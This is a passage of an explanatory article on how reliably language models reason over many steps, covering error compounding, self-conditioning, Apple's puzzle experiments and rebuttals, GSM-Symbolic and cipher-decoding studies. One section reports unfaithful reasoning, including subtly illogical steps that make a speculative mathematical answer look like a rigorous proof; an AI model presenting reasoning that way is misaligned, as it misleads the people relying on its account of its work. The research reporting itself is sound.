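To test the theory, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on sequences of six Greek letters. The five operations were reversing the sequence, swapping certain letters, doubling every letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. Each training set contained about 5,000 steps in total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

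| Training problems | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| One step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

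In another experiment, one of the operations appeared in training only in one-step problems, while the others also appeared in longer ones. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

The model's written steps listed the remaining operations and the current sequence. Removing this record lowered average accuracy from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, but by only about one point on three-step problems. Without the record, the model has to work out from the original question which steps it has already done, which becomes harder as the chain gets longer. The size of the drop is uncertain because accuracy on one operation varied by about 20 points between training runs.

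The team also trained two models on school mathematics. Trained on written solutions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 19.4% when trained only on the answers. Its score barely changed when the researchers chose training problems on less similar topics or with unusual numbers of steps. But the training and test problems came from the same family, so this is weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar problems.

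### Does each step stay familiar?

The theorem and the "mirage" experiments are compatible. The theorem uses the risk of each step as it occurs *in the new chain*. Zhao and colleagues' network had applied F1 as a second step before, but the second step of F1 F1 was still unfamiliar because the preceding text showed that the first step had also been F1. The risk of that step was close to its maximum, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Liang and colleagues have another version for cases where the training steps are distributed differently from those in the new chain. For each step, it adds the largest gap in average loss between the two distributions across all the possible predictors.

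The most likely reason for the different outcomes is variety in the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained on only three combinations, and whenever F1 came first, F2 came second, so the network could ignore the second instruction in those cases. Liang and colleagues' model practised every operation on its own and most of them in many combinations, so this shortcut would often have failed. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' pretrained models also did badly on the new combination, scoring 8.5% (LLaMA) and 0.01% (Qwen). Adding one-step problems and several more operations to the "mirage" data would directly test whether variety matters.

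Even in Liang and colleagues' experiments, the steps became less familiar as the chains grew. The model trained on one-step problems solved 91.8% of three-step problems. If its steps had been equally reliable in longer chains, it would have solved about 77% of nine-step problems (0.918³), but it solved 22.3%. A longer chain starts with a longer list of remaining operations, and repeated doubling can produce longer sequences of letters. Even a step with a familiar operation can therefore require length generalisation.

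### From small models to large ones

The limit on fixed depth applies to a transformer of any size, because it depends only on the number of layers staying the same as the input grows. The available tests on larger models are consistent with this limit. He and colleagues gave open reasoning models the rearrangement problem in words, and without their chains of thought the models did no better than chance. GPT-5 likewise improved in Altabaa and colleagues' tests once reasoning was switched on.

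It is much less clear how far the "mirage" results carry over. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and in the two larger pretrained models. But the further training may itself have made the pretrained models narrow. After training on two-step problems, both solved every two-step problem but none of the easier one-step problems, apparently because they had learned always to write two steps. Sean Goedecke objects on his blog that such a toy task cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language.

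The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that failures of smaller, open models may not extend to the newest commercial ones. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model used its own chain of thought, without a proof checker. The proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that chains of thought fail under even moderate shifts from the training data, but it doesn't refute that claim, because the model's training data is secret.

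### A wrong step in the middle

Liang and colleagues' theorem treats any mistake as if it ruined the answer. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested whether models recover from mistakes. They gave 13 models the first part of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem, either unchanged or with an error inserted, and asked for the rest. They used 100 problems for each type of error.

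In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The altered solution stated that 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the inserted error a typo and recalculated correctly. Mistral Large also recalculated correctly but never identified the error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models when the inserted error was a wrong calculation.

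| Model | Correct beginning | Wrong calculation inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

Larger models were generally much better at recovering. Aravindan and Kejriwal do not mark GPT-5.2's seven-point drop as statistically significant. Other changes lowered accuracy less on average. Switching units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, lowered it by about 9 points, but many questions didn't specify a unit, so some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable. A false claim attributed to the problem's author lowered accuracy by 3 points, missing steps by 2, and irrelevant remarks by less than 1.

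The inserted errors were often blatant, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and the problems were easy enough for a strong model to start again from the question. A model's own mistakes are likely to look more plausible and may occur in a chain too long to redo. The results show that capable models don't simply copy a wrong number forward, but these models may catch their own errors less often than the results suggest.

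### Right answers from invalid steps

Zhao and colleagues' letter task shows how a chain can contain a wrong step and still end correctly. The researchers trained a network only on F1 F2 and tested it on F2 F1. For APPL, the correct intermediate string was now PPLA, but the network applied the operations in the trained order and wrote NCCY. Its answer, CCYN, was still right because the two operations give the same result in either order. Every answer in the test was right even though every intermediate string was wrong. When the researchers used two operations whose order does matter, moving the first letter to the end and reversing the string, every answer was wrong too.

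Similar mismatches occur in larger models. Quanta Magazine describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct solution. A separate study tested open reasoning models on mathematics questions and found that 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answer.

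Kambhampati hypothesizes that the written tokens mainly make it easier for the model to retrieve something close to the answer from its training, so their literal meaning matters little. This may be right for problems that a model could nearly solve without writing out steps, but it cannot fully explain tasks like the cup problem, where the chain has to carry intermediate results. However, the theorems of He and colleagues do not require those results to be readable by people, so a chain may hold results the model needs and still be invalid as an argument in English.

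*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found two kinds of bad argument in ordinary use. In the first, a model might switch its reasoning between logically equivalent versions of a question. Rates among frontier models ranged from 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking to 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but were much higher for some smaller models, at about 13% for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all of these. In the second kind of argument, subtly illogical steps made a speculative answer to a hard mathematics problem look like a rigorous proof.

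## How errors build up over many steps

A model can be very reliable at each step of a task and still usually fail the whole task. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

p × p × … × p = p^n

With p = 0.99, a task of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, but a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to that rate:

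n = ln s ÷ ln p

For an even chance at 99% per step, n is −0.693 ÷ −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of no error, to 138. Accuracy of 99.9% raises it to 693. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk but drew a pessimistic conclusion, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They use the same arithmetic but disagree about how far the error rate will fall.

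### Correction and correlation

Self-correction can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The checking has to be accurate, though. If the model also changes one right step in 100 to a wrong one, the chance drops to about 33%, which is lower than with no correction.

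Errors may also be correlated. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, because the errors are concentrated in tasks it would probably have failed anyway. It completes half of 1,000-step tasks, whereas p^n gives 0.004%. The bound by Liang and colleagues adds up the risks of the steps and holds however the errors are correlated, but it allows a failure rate of 100% for 100 steps with a 1% risk each.

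Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026) found that p^n, the accuracy expected if each of n steps is independently correct with probability p, fits models badly on long, repetitive tasks such as adding numbers or reversing lists. They propose that attention gives each token a slightly wrong weight. In their account, because these tasks use only a few different tokens, such as the ten digits, the errors tend to push in the same direction and add up as the input gets longer. The model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

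Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and a number q that roughly counts the wrong tokens competing with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, taking the length at which each formula gives 50% as the unit.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
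|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 94% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 25% | 16% |
| Four | 6% | 4% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted most of the results closely, deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A version in which the small errors partly cancel out fitted about as well, so the data do not establish exactly what happens inside attention.

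### Keeping a running total

A model can fail a long task even if it can work out what to do. Sinha and colleagues distinguish *planning*, deciding on the steps, from *execution*, carrying them out, and they designed a task that requires only execution. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of its five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

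In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any steps. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant p. An answer counted as right if it added the new number correctly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried forward could not alone explain the drop. To find the cause, the researchers wrote the earlier part of the conversation themselves and controlled how many of the model's supposed answers were wrong. With no errors in that history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the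 conversation caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. A plausible explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse when it did. Self-conditioning matters only when a single mistake doesn't ruin the task. In that case, it makes a second error more likely just when the model needs to recover from the first.

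Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or they may have worked out each turn from scratch because the conversation no longer included their earlier chains of thought. Removing the history also helped the models that did not reason. The result fits Aravindan and Kejriwal's finding that stronger models usually recover from an inserted error.

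Written steps also let models do much more in one turn. Without them, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and still get at least 80% of totals right, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one per 10,000 additions. This task is easier than one like tracking the cups, where each step depends on the one before, because numbers can be added in any order. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be able to add more numbers.

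### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about long tasks began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They argued that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". Their evidence came from four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
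- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move in 25 attempts at each size.

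On the easiest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left, and o3-mini showed the largest decline.

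Two further results suggested that the models had a more serious problem than failing to devise a solution. Even when given an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it typically went wrong by the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web.

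### Objections and a revision

Alex Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which he credits to Claude Opus. One of his objections was plainly right. The Apple team had used a three-person boat in all the larger River Crossing puzzles. With that boat, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them.

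Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks take 82,000, which is over the limit. In someone else's rerun, a model wrote that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens, and most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. His first version overestimated the tokens needed because it assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step.

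Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could produce the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that surely appeared many times in their training data. Writing it is also a different skill from carrying out 32,767 moves without an error.

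In a revised version of their paper, the Apple team removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They kept their conclusion because the models had mostly failed at River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs. They also showed that output limits could not explain most of the Tower of Hanoi failures. With eight disks, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 required, long before the model could have run out of tokens.

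Shojaee and colleagues also tested the suggestion that the models failed because random sampling eventually picks a bad token. When DeepSeek-R1 always took its most probable token, it failed earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not accumulated errors in general, since the most probable token can also be wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight, which take 255. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the compounding formula gives about 66% with eight disks, so the collapse was much too steep for independent errors at a constant rate. Raju and Netrapalli's formula with q = 2 gives 4%. That value of q is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that small errors that add up can cause a sudden collapse without any separate breakdown of reasoning.

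Accumulated errors are a weaker explanation for River Crossing, because 11 moves leave little room for them to build up. The difficulty is probably in finding a safe sequence at all. The algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping also helps less than it might seem to, because following it means trying possible moves and backtracking when they fail, which can take far more steps than the solution itself. The Apple results therefore seem to include failures of both execution and search, and neither side's explanation covers both.

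### Reruns with newer models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. It did worse when two copies took turns, and with four or more disks the copies often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

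On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger boat allows a simple routine that the model can repeat, while the smaller one leaves very few safe sequences of moves. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

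Later models fail at higher levels of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty, GPT-5 Pro was reliable up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third. The Tower of Hanoi was among the puzzles on which models got furthest.

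More recent models still have limits when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on symbolic problems with a depth of 15, 127 or 255. At a depth of 15, Sol solved all ten problems and Opus six, but both did much worse at the greater depths, although every request ran to completion. When the models could write and run code, both solved all ten of the shallow problems, and their accuracy per step stayed far steadier at depth. The Apple team had excluded tools because they wanted to test reasoning, not to get answers. That was reasonable for their question, but their results are little guide to how a model with a code interpreter would perform.

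Models have improved quickly on hard Sudokus and mazes. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in either set, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026). In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the first 50 Sudokus and 26% of the first 50 mazes. In 14 of its 23 Sudoku failures it reached the output limit, and in only three did it give an answer that broke the rules. The objection about output limits is therefore serious for some current tests, although it was mostly wrong about the Tower of Hanoi in 2025.

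### Several tasks in one prompt

Something similar to the shrinking chains of thought in the Apple experiments happens in ordinary use, where people often put several questions in one prompt. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*. For each model, they selected questions it had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put up to 20 of them in a single prompt. The questions were unrelated and the researchers marked each answer separately, so compounding could not lower the scores. If the questions didn't affect one another, accuracy per question would have stayed the same.

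Instead, with ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, and that of several smaller open models fell much more. Accuracy also fell on mathematics problems, but not on two sets of questions that require little reasoning. Most responses filled less than a quarter of the available context, so the models had not run out of room.

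In the open models, the researchers could count the tokens that each question received in the chain of thought. The share that remained, compared with asking the question alone, was roughly

k^m

where k is the number of questions and m is negative, with a median of −0.54 across models and datasets. With ten questions, each therefore gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Nobody had told the models to be brief, so Li and colleagues call this an *implicit thinking budget*.

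Long and short chains of thought shrank by about the same proportion, but the effect on accuracy differed. A model that uses 1,000 tokens on a question asked alone may need only 200 of them, so it could still answer with 290. If it uses 8,000 tokens on a harder question and needs most of them, it could not answer with 2,300. Accuracy did fall most on questions with long chains, as expected from this explanation. When the researchers cut the chains short themselves, the pattern was the same but the losses were larger. Each model also tended to fail on the same questions when the size and order of the groups changed, though those questions differed between models.

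A further test supports the explanation. When the researchers put the vulnerable questions into small groups and the others into large ones, accuracy stayed about as high as when they asked each question separately, and token use fell by 43% on average. Reinforcement learning partly protects against the loss of accuracy. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the version after reinforcement learning shortened its reasoning as much as the earlier ones but lost less accuracy.

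The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 5. The 7-point loss applies to questions it answers reliably when asked one at a time. Across all the GPQA-Diamond questions, in random groups of six, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.7% after rounding. It used 18% fewer tokens per question, a much smaller reduction than in most of the open models, and the team could not trace how it divided its reasoning among the questions. Why models shorten their reasoning is still unknown. One possibility is that their training contained few prompts with many hard questions, so they never learned how long a response to such a prompt should be.

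### Where a chain first goes wrong

The formula p^n treats every step as equally risky. But most steps in a chain of thought are routine, and a few decisions, such as which method to try, may account for most of the risk. A chain of 1,000 steps with only five risky ones, each 95% reliable, would succeed 77% of the time.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found some support for this. They divided a small reasoning model's chains of thought on competition mathematics problems into paragraphs. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each paragraph introduced an error that prevented a correct answer, and people checked its judgements. More than 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid reasoning were in the first 30% of the text. In 43.5% of the flawed chains, only one paragraph was invalid, and the rest followed sensibly from a wrong premise.

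At these points the model was unusually uncertain about its next token, as measured by entropy. The team also had the model continue several times from the last valid paragraph. In over 20% of failed chains, at least one new attempt reached the right answer, so the model could solve those problems but had made an error along the way. The other failures may reflect a gap in ability or too few attempts.

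The 85% figure probably exaggerates how early the errors occur. Failed chains were much longer than successful ones, mostly because the model kept writing after its mistake. An error in the tenth paragraph, which would be halfway through a 20-paragraph chain, is only a tenth of the way through a 100-paragraph one. The analysis also covered only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model that checks its work might fail at different points.

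### Scattered or systematic errors

A wrong turn that a second attempt avoids is a different problem from a mistake that a model makes every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, measured the balance between the two. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

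Suppose two models each get 75% of yes-or-no answers right. One always answers the same three-quarters of the questions correctly and fails the rest. Its error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The other has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its average is 0.25 short of the target, so its squared bias is 0.0625. Its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which is 75% of the total error of 0.25. A majority vote over many attempts would correct nearly all of the second model's errors and none of the first's.

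Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, and some of these models on programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the tendency of harder questions to prompt longer reasoning does not fully explain it. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

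Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were equally or more scattered, though that trend was noisy. Because incoherence is a share of the error, it can rise even as a model makes fewer errors. Larger reasoning budgets reduced incoherence somewhat, so longer reasoning doesn't always produce more scatter.

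Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes well beyond their evidence. Most of their tests measured whether a model gives the same answer twice, but a system could easily vary its answers or methods and still favour one kind of outcome. Scattered errors are also easy to remove only when someone can make several attempts and compare the results, which is often impossible once an action has had effects in the world.

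## The same problem in other words

Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but only for one wording. Rewording tests cover more versions of a problem by changing its names, numbers or order, or adding an irrelevant detail, while keeping the solution method the same. Researchers can try only a sample of the possible wordings. Whether any machine could get all of them right is a separate, mathematical question.

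Even a large fall in accuracy may have little to do with reasoning. The original score may have been too high because the questions and answers were in the training data, a problem called *contamination*. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an added detail can make a question ambiguous. A small fall may be due to chance, since a model with a 90% chance of solving each question will score below 87% or above 93% on about a quarter of all sets of 100 questions.

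### Fifty versions of a hundred questions

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems, into templates. In each template, the names and numbers are variables, and a few conditions keep the question sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. The researchers, several of whom later worked on Apple's puzzle experiments, tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. In most tests the prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps and always chose the most probable token.

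Scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst results were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Changing the numbers caused more variation than changing the names. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical new set. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching each question to similar ones from their training rather than reasoning formally.

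The spread sounds alarming, but ordinary chance would produce one at least as large. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The team wrote that a grade-school student who really understood the mathematics would not vary this much when only the names changed. Yet a student who slips on one question in 20 would have a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst of 50 sets.

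A model that always chooses its most probable token should give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, so the spread in scores must come from the names and numbers. If the models had solved or failed each template regardless of the values in it, they would have scored the same on every set. They must therefore have solved some templates for some values and not for others, as would anyone who makes occasional slips in arithmetic.

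The gap between the original questions and the new ones is harder to dismiss. If every model found the two sets equally difficult and the models' results were independent, the chance of 21 or more of the 25 doing better on the originals would be about 1 in 2,200. The results are not fully independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals and would all have benefited if these happened to be slightly easier. But the team kept the numbers close to the original ranges and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic.

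Contamination is the more likely explanation for much of the gap, because GSM8K had been public since 2021. The pattern across models also supports this. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, lost almost no accuracy on the new questions, while Gemma2-9B and several Phi models lost considerably more. A general inability to reason should have affected Llama3-8B at least as badly as it affected those models.

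The team also lengthened some questions. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings that to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the scores became more spread out. The added clauses change more than the wording, because they make the solution longer and give the models more chances to make a mistake. The wider spread follows largely from the lower accuracy. By the formula above, the standard deviation is 3 points at 90% accuracy and 4.9 points at 60%, so the wider spread is poor evidence that the models were searching for patterns and finding it harder.

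### Five small kiwis

The most striking losses in accuracy came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such questions fell for every model that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and substantially even for o1-preview.

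Losses of that size are far beyond sampling noise. Contamination cannot explain them either, since the models did much better on questions with equally new numbers and no extra clause. Ambiguity may explain a few of the errors. Nearly every number matters in school exercises, so a reader could take the remark about size as a hint to leave out the small kiwis. But the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, so the small ones should be counted.

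The team tried to make the right method obvious by putting eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, into the prompt. Several models did no better, but others improved considerably, including some that were much weaker on ordinary questions. This pattern is hard to explain if the test measures mathematical understanding. Examples from other questions with irrelevant clauses made no difference to Llama-3-8B and slightly lowered the accuracy of a Phi-3 model.

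All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's 2026 experiments, which used GSM8K problems and included several newer models, irrelevant remarks made almost no difference. The comparison is loose because those remarks were in a partial solution, not in the question. But it suggests that newer training has removed most of this weakness, at least on easy arithmetic, and it counts against the Apple team's view that the problem was too deep for further training to fix easily.

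### The pull of probable text

Changes that leave a problem's logic alone can still change how probable its answer is as text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would affect how well language models perform. They argued that researchers had for years judged the models by tests designed for people, and that a better way to find the models' weaknesses was to start from the task that shaped them, which is predicting each token from the ones before it (autoregression).

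Their prediction rests on Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input given output) × P(output)

The last factor is how common the output is as text in general. Decoding a cipher has only one right answer, so in principle the other factor is zero for every wrong answer and commonness makes no difference. In practice, a network almost never gives an alternative a probability of exactly zero. GPT-4 decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose that the enciphered letters fit Annathon nine times as well, but Annabeth is 20 times as common. Multiplying the two factors then favors Annabeth, the wrong name, by 20 to 9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does. The calculation also doesn't explain every error. In the same sentence, GPT-4 turned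 "Copyright" into "Prophetic", which is no more natural before "Users".

The main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answers were sentences from a news site, but only 13% when they were improbable strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Similarly, GPT-4 reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

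The commonness of the task mattered as well. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of tasks that follow nearly the same procedure.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Other version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
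| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Some of the rare versions may be slightly harder in themselves, as taking the second letter of a word probably is. But difficulty cannot explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but below 3% on all 22 of the less common shifts, including the shift of 2. The last row is a control. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while descending order came up only 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4's accuracy was almost equal for those two orders.

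GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 8, it answered "Say what you, think and then be silent" when the correct decoding was "But this time, there may also be another reason". The researchers had asked for answers without written steps, which suits comparing easier and harder cases but gives little evidence of the best a model can do.

### Probability and reasoning models

A reasoning model could decode these ciphers by shifting the letters one at a time. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

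The differences between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but o1-preview scored so high that the original tests could have been too easy to reveal them. The team therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It was also better at a shift of 13 than at the much rarer shift of 12, except when the answers were highly probable. On acronyms, it was nearly as accurate with second letters (99.9%) as with first letters (100%), but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

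McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect a reasoning model both when it writes its steps and when it decides which line of reasoning to trust. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, a 2025 study of shift ciphers, supports the idea that plausibility affects how models check their work. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B repeatedly questioned their decoded text because it "does not make sense in English". That check is sensible for a real message but not for random letters. People have a related weakness called belief bias, a tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they find believable.

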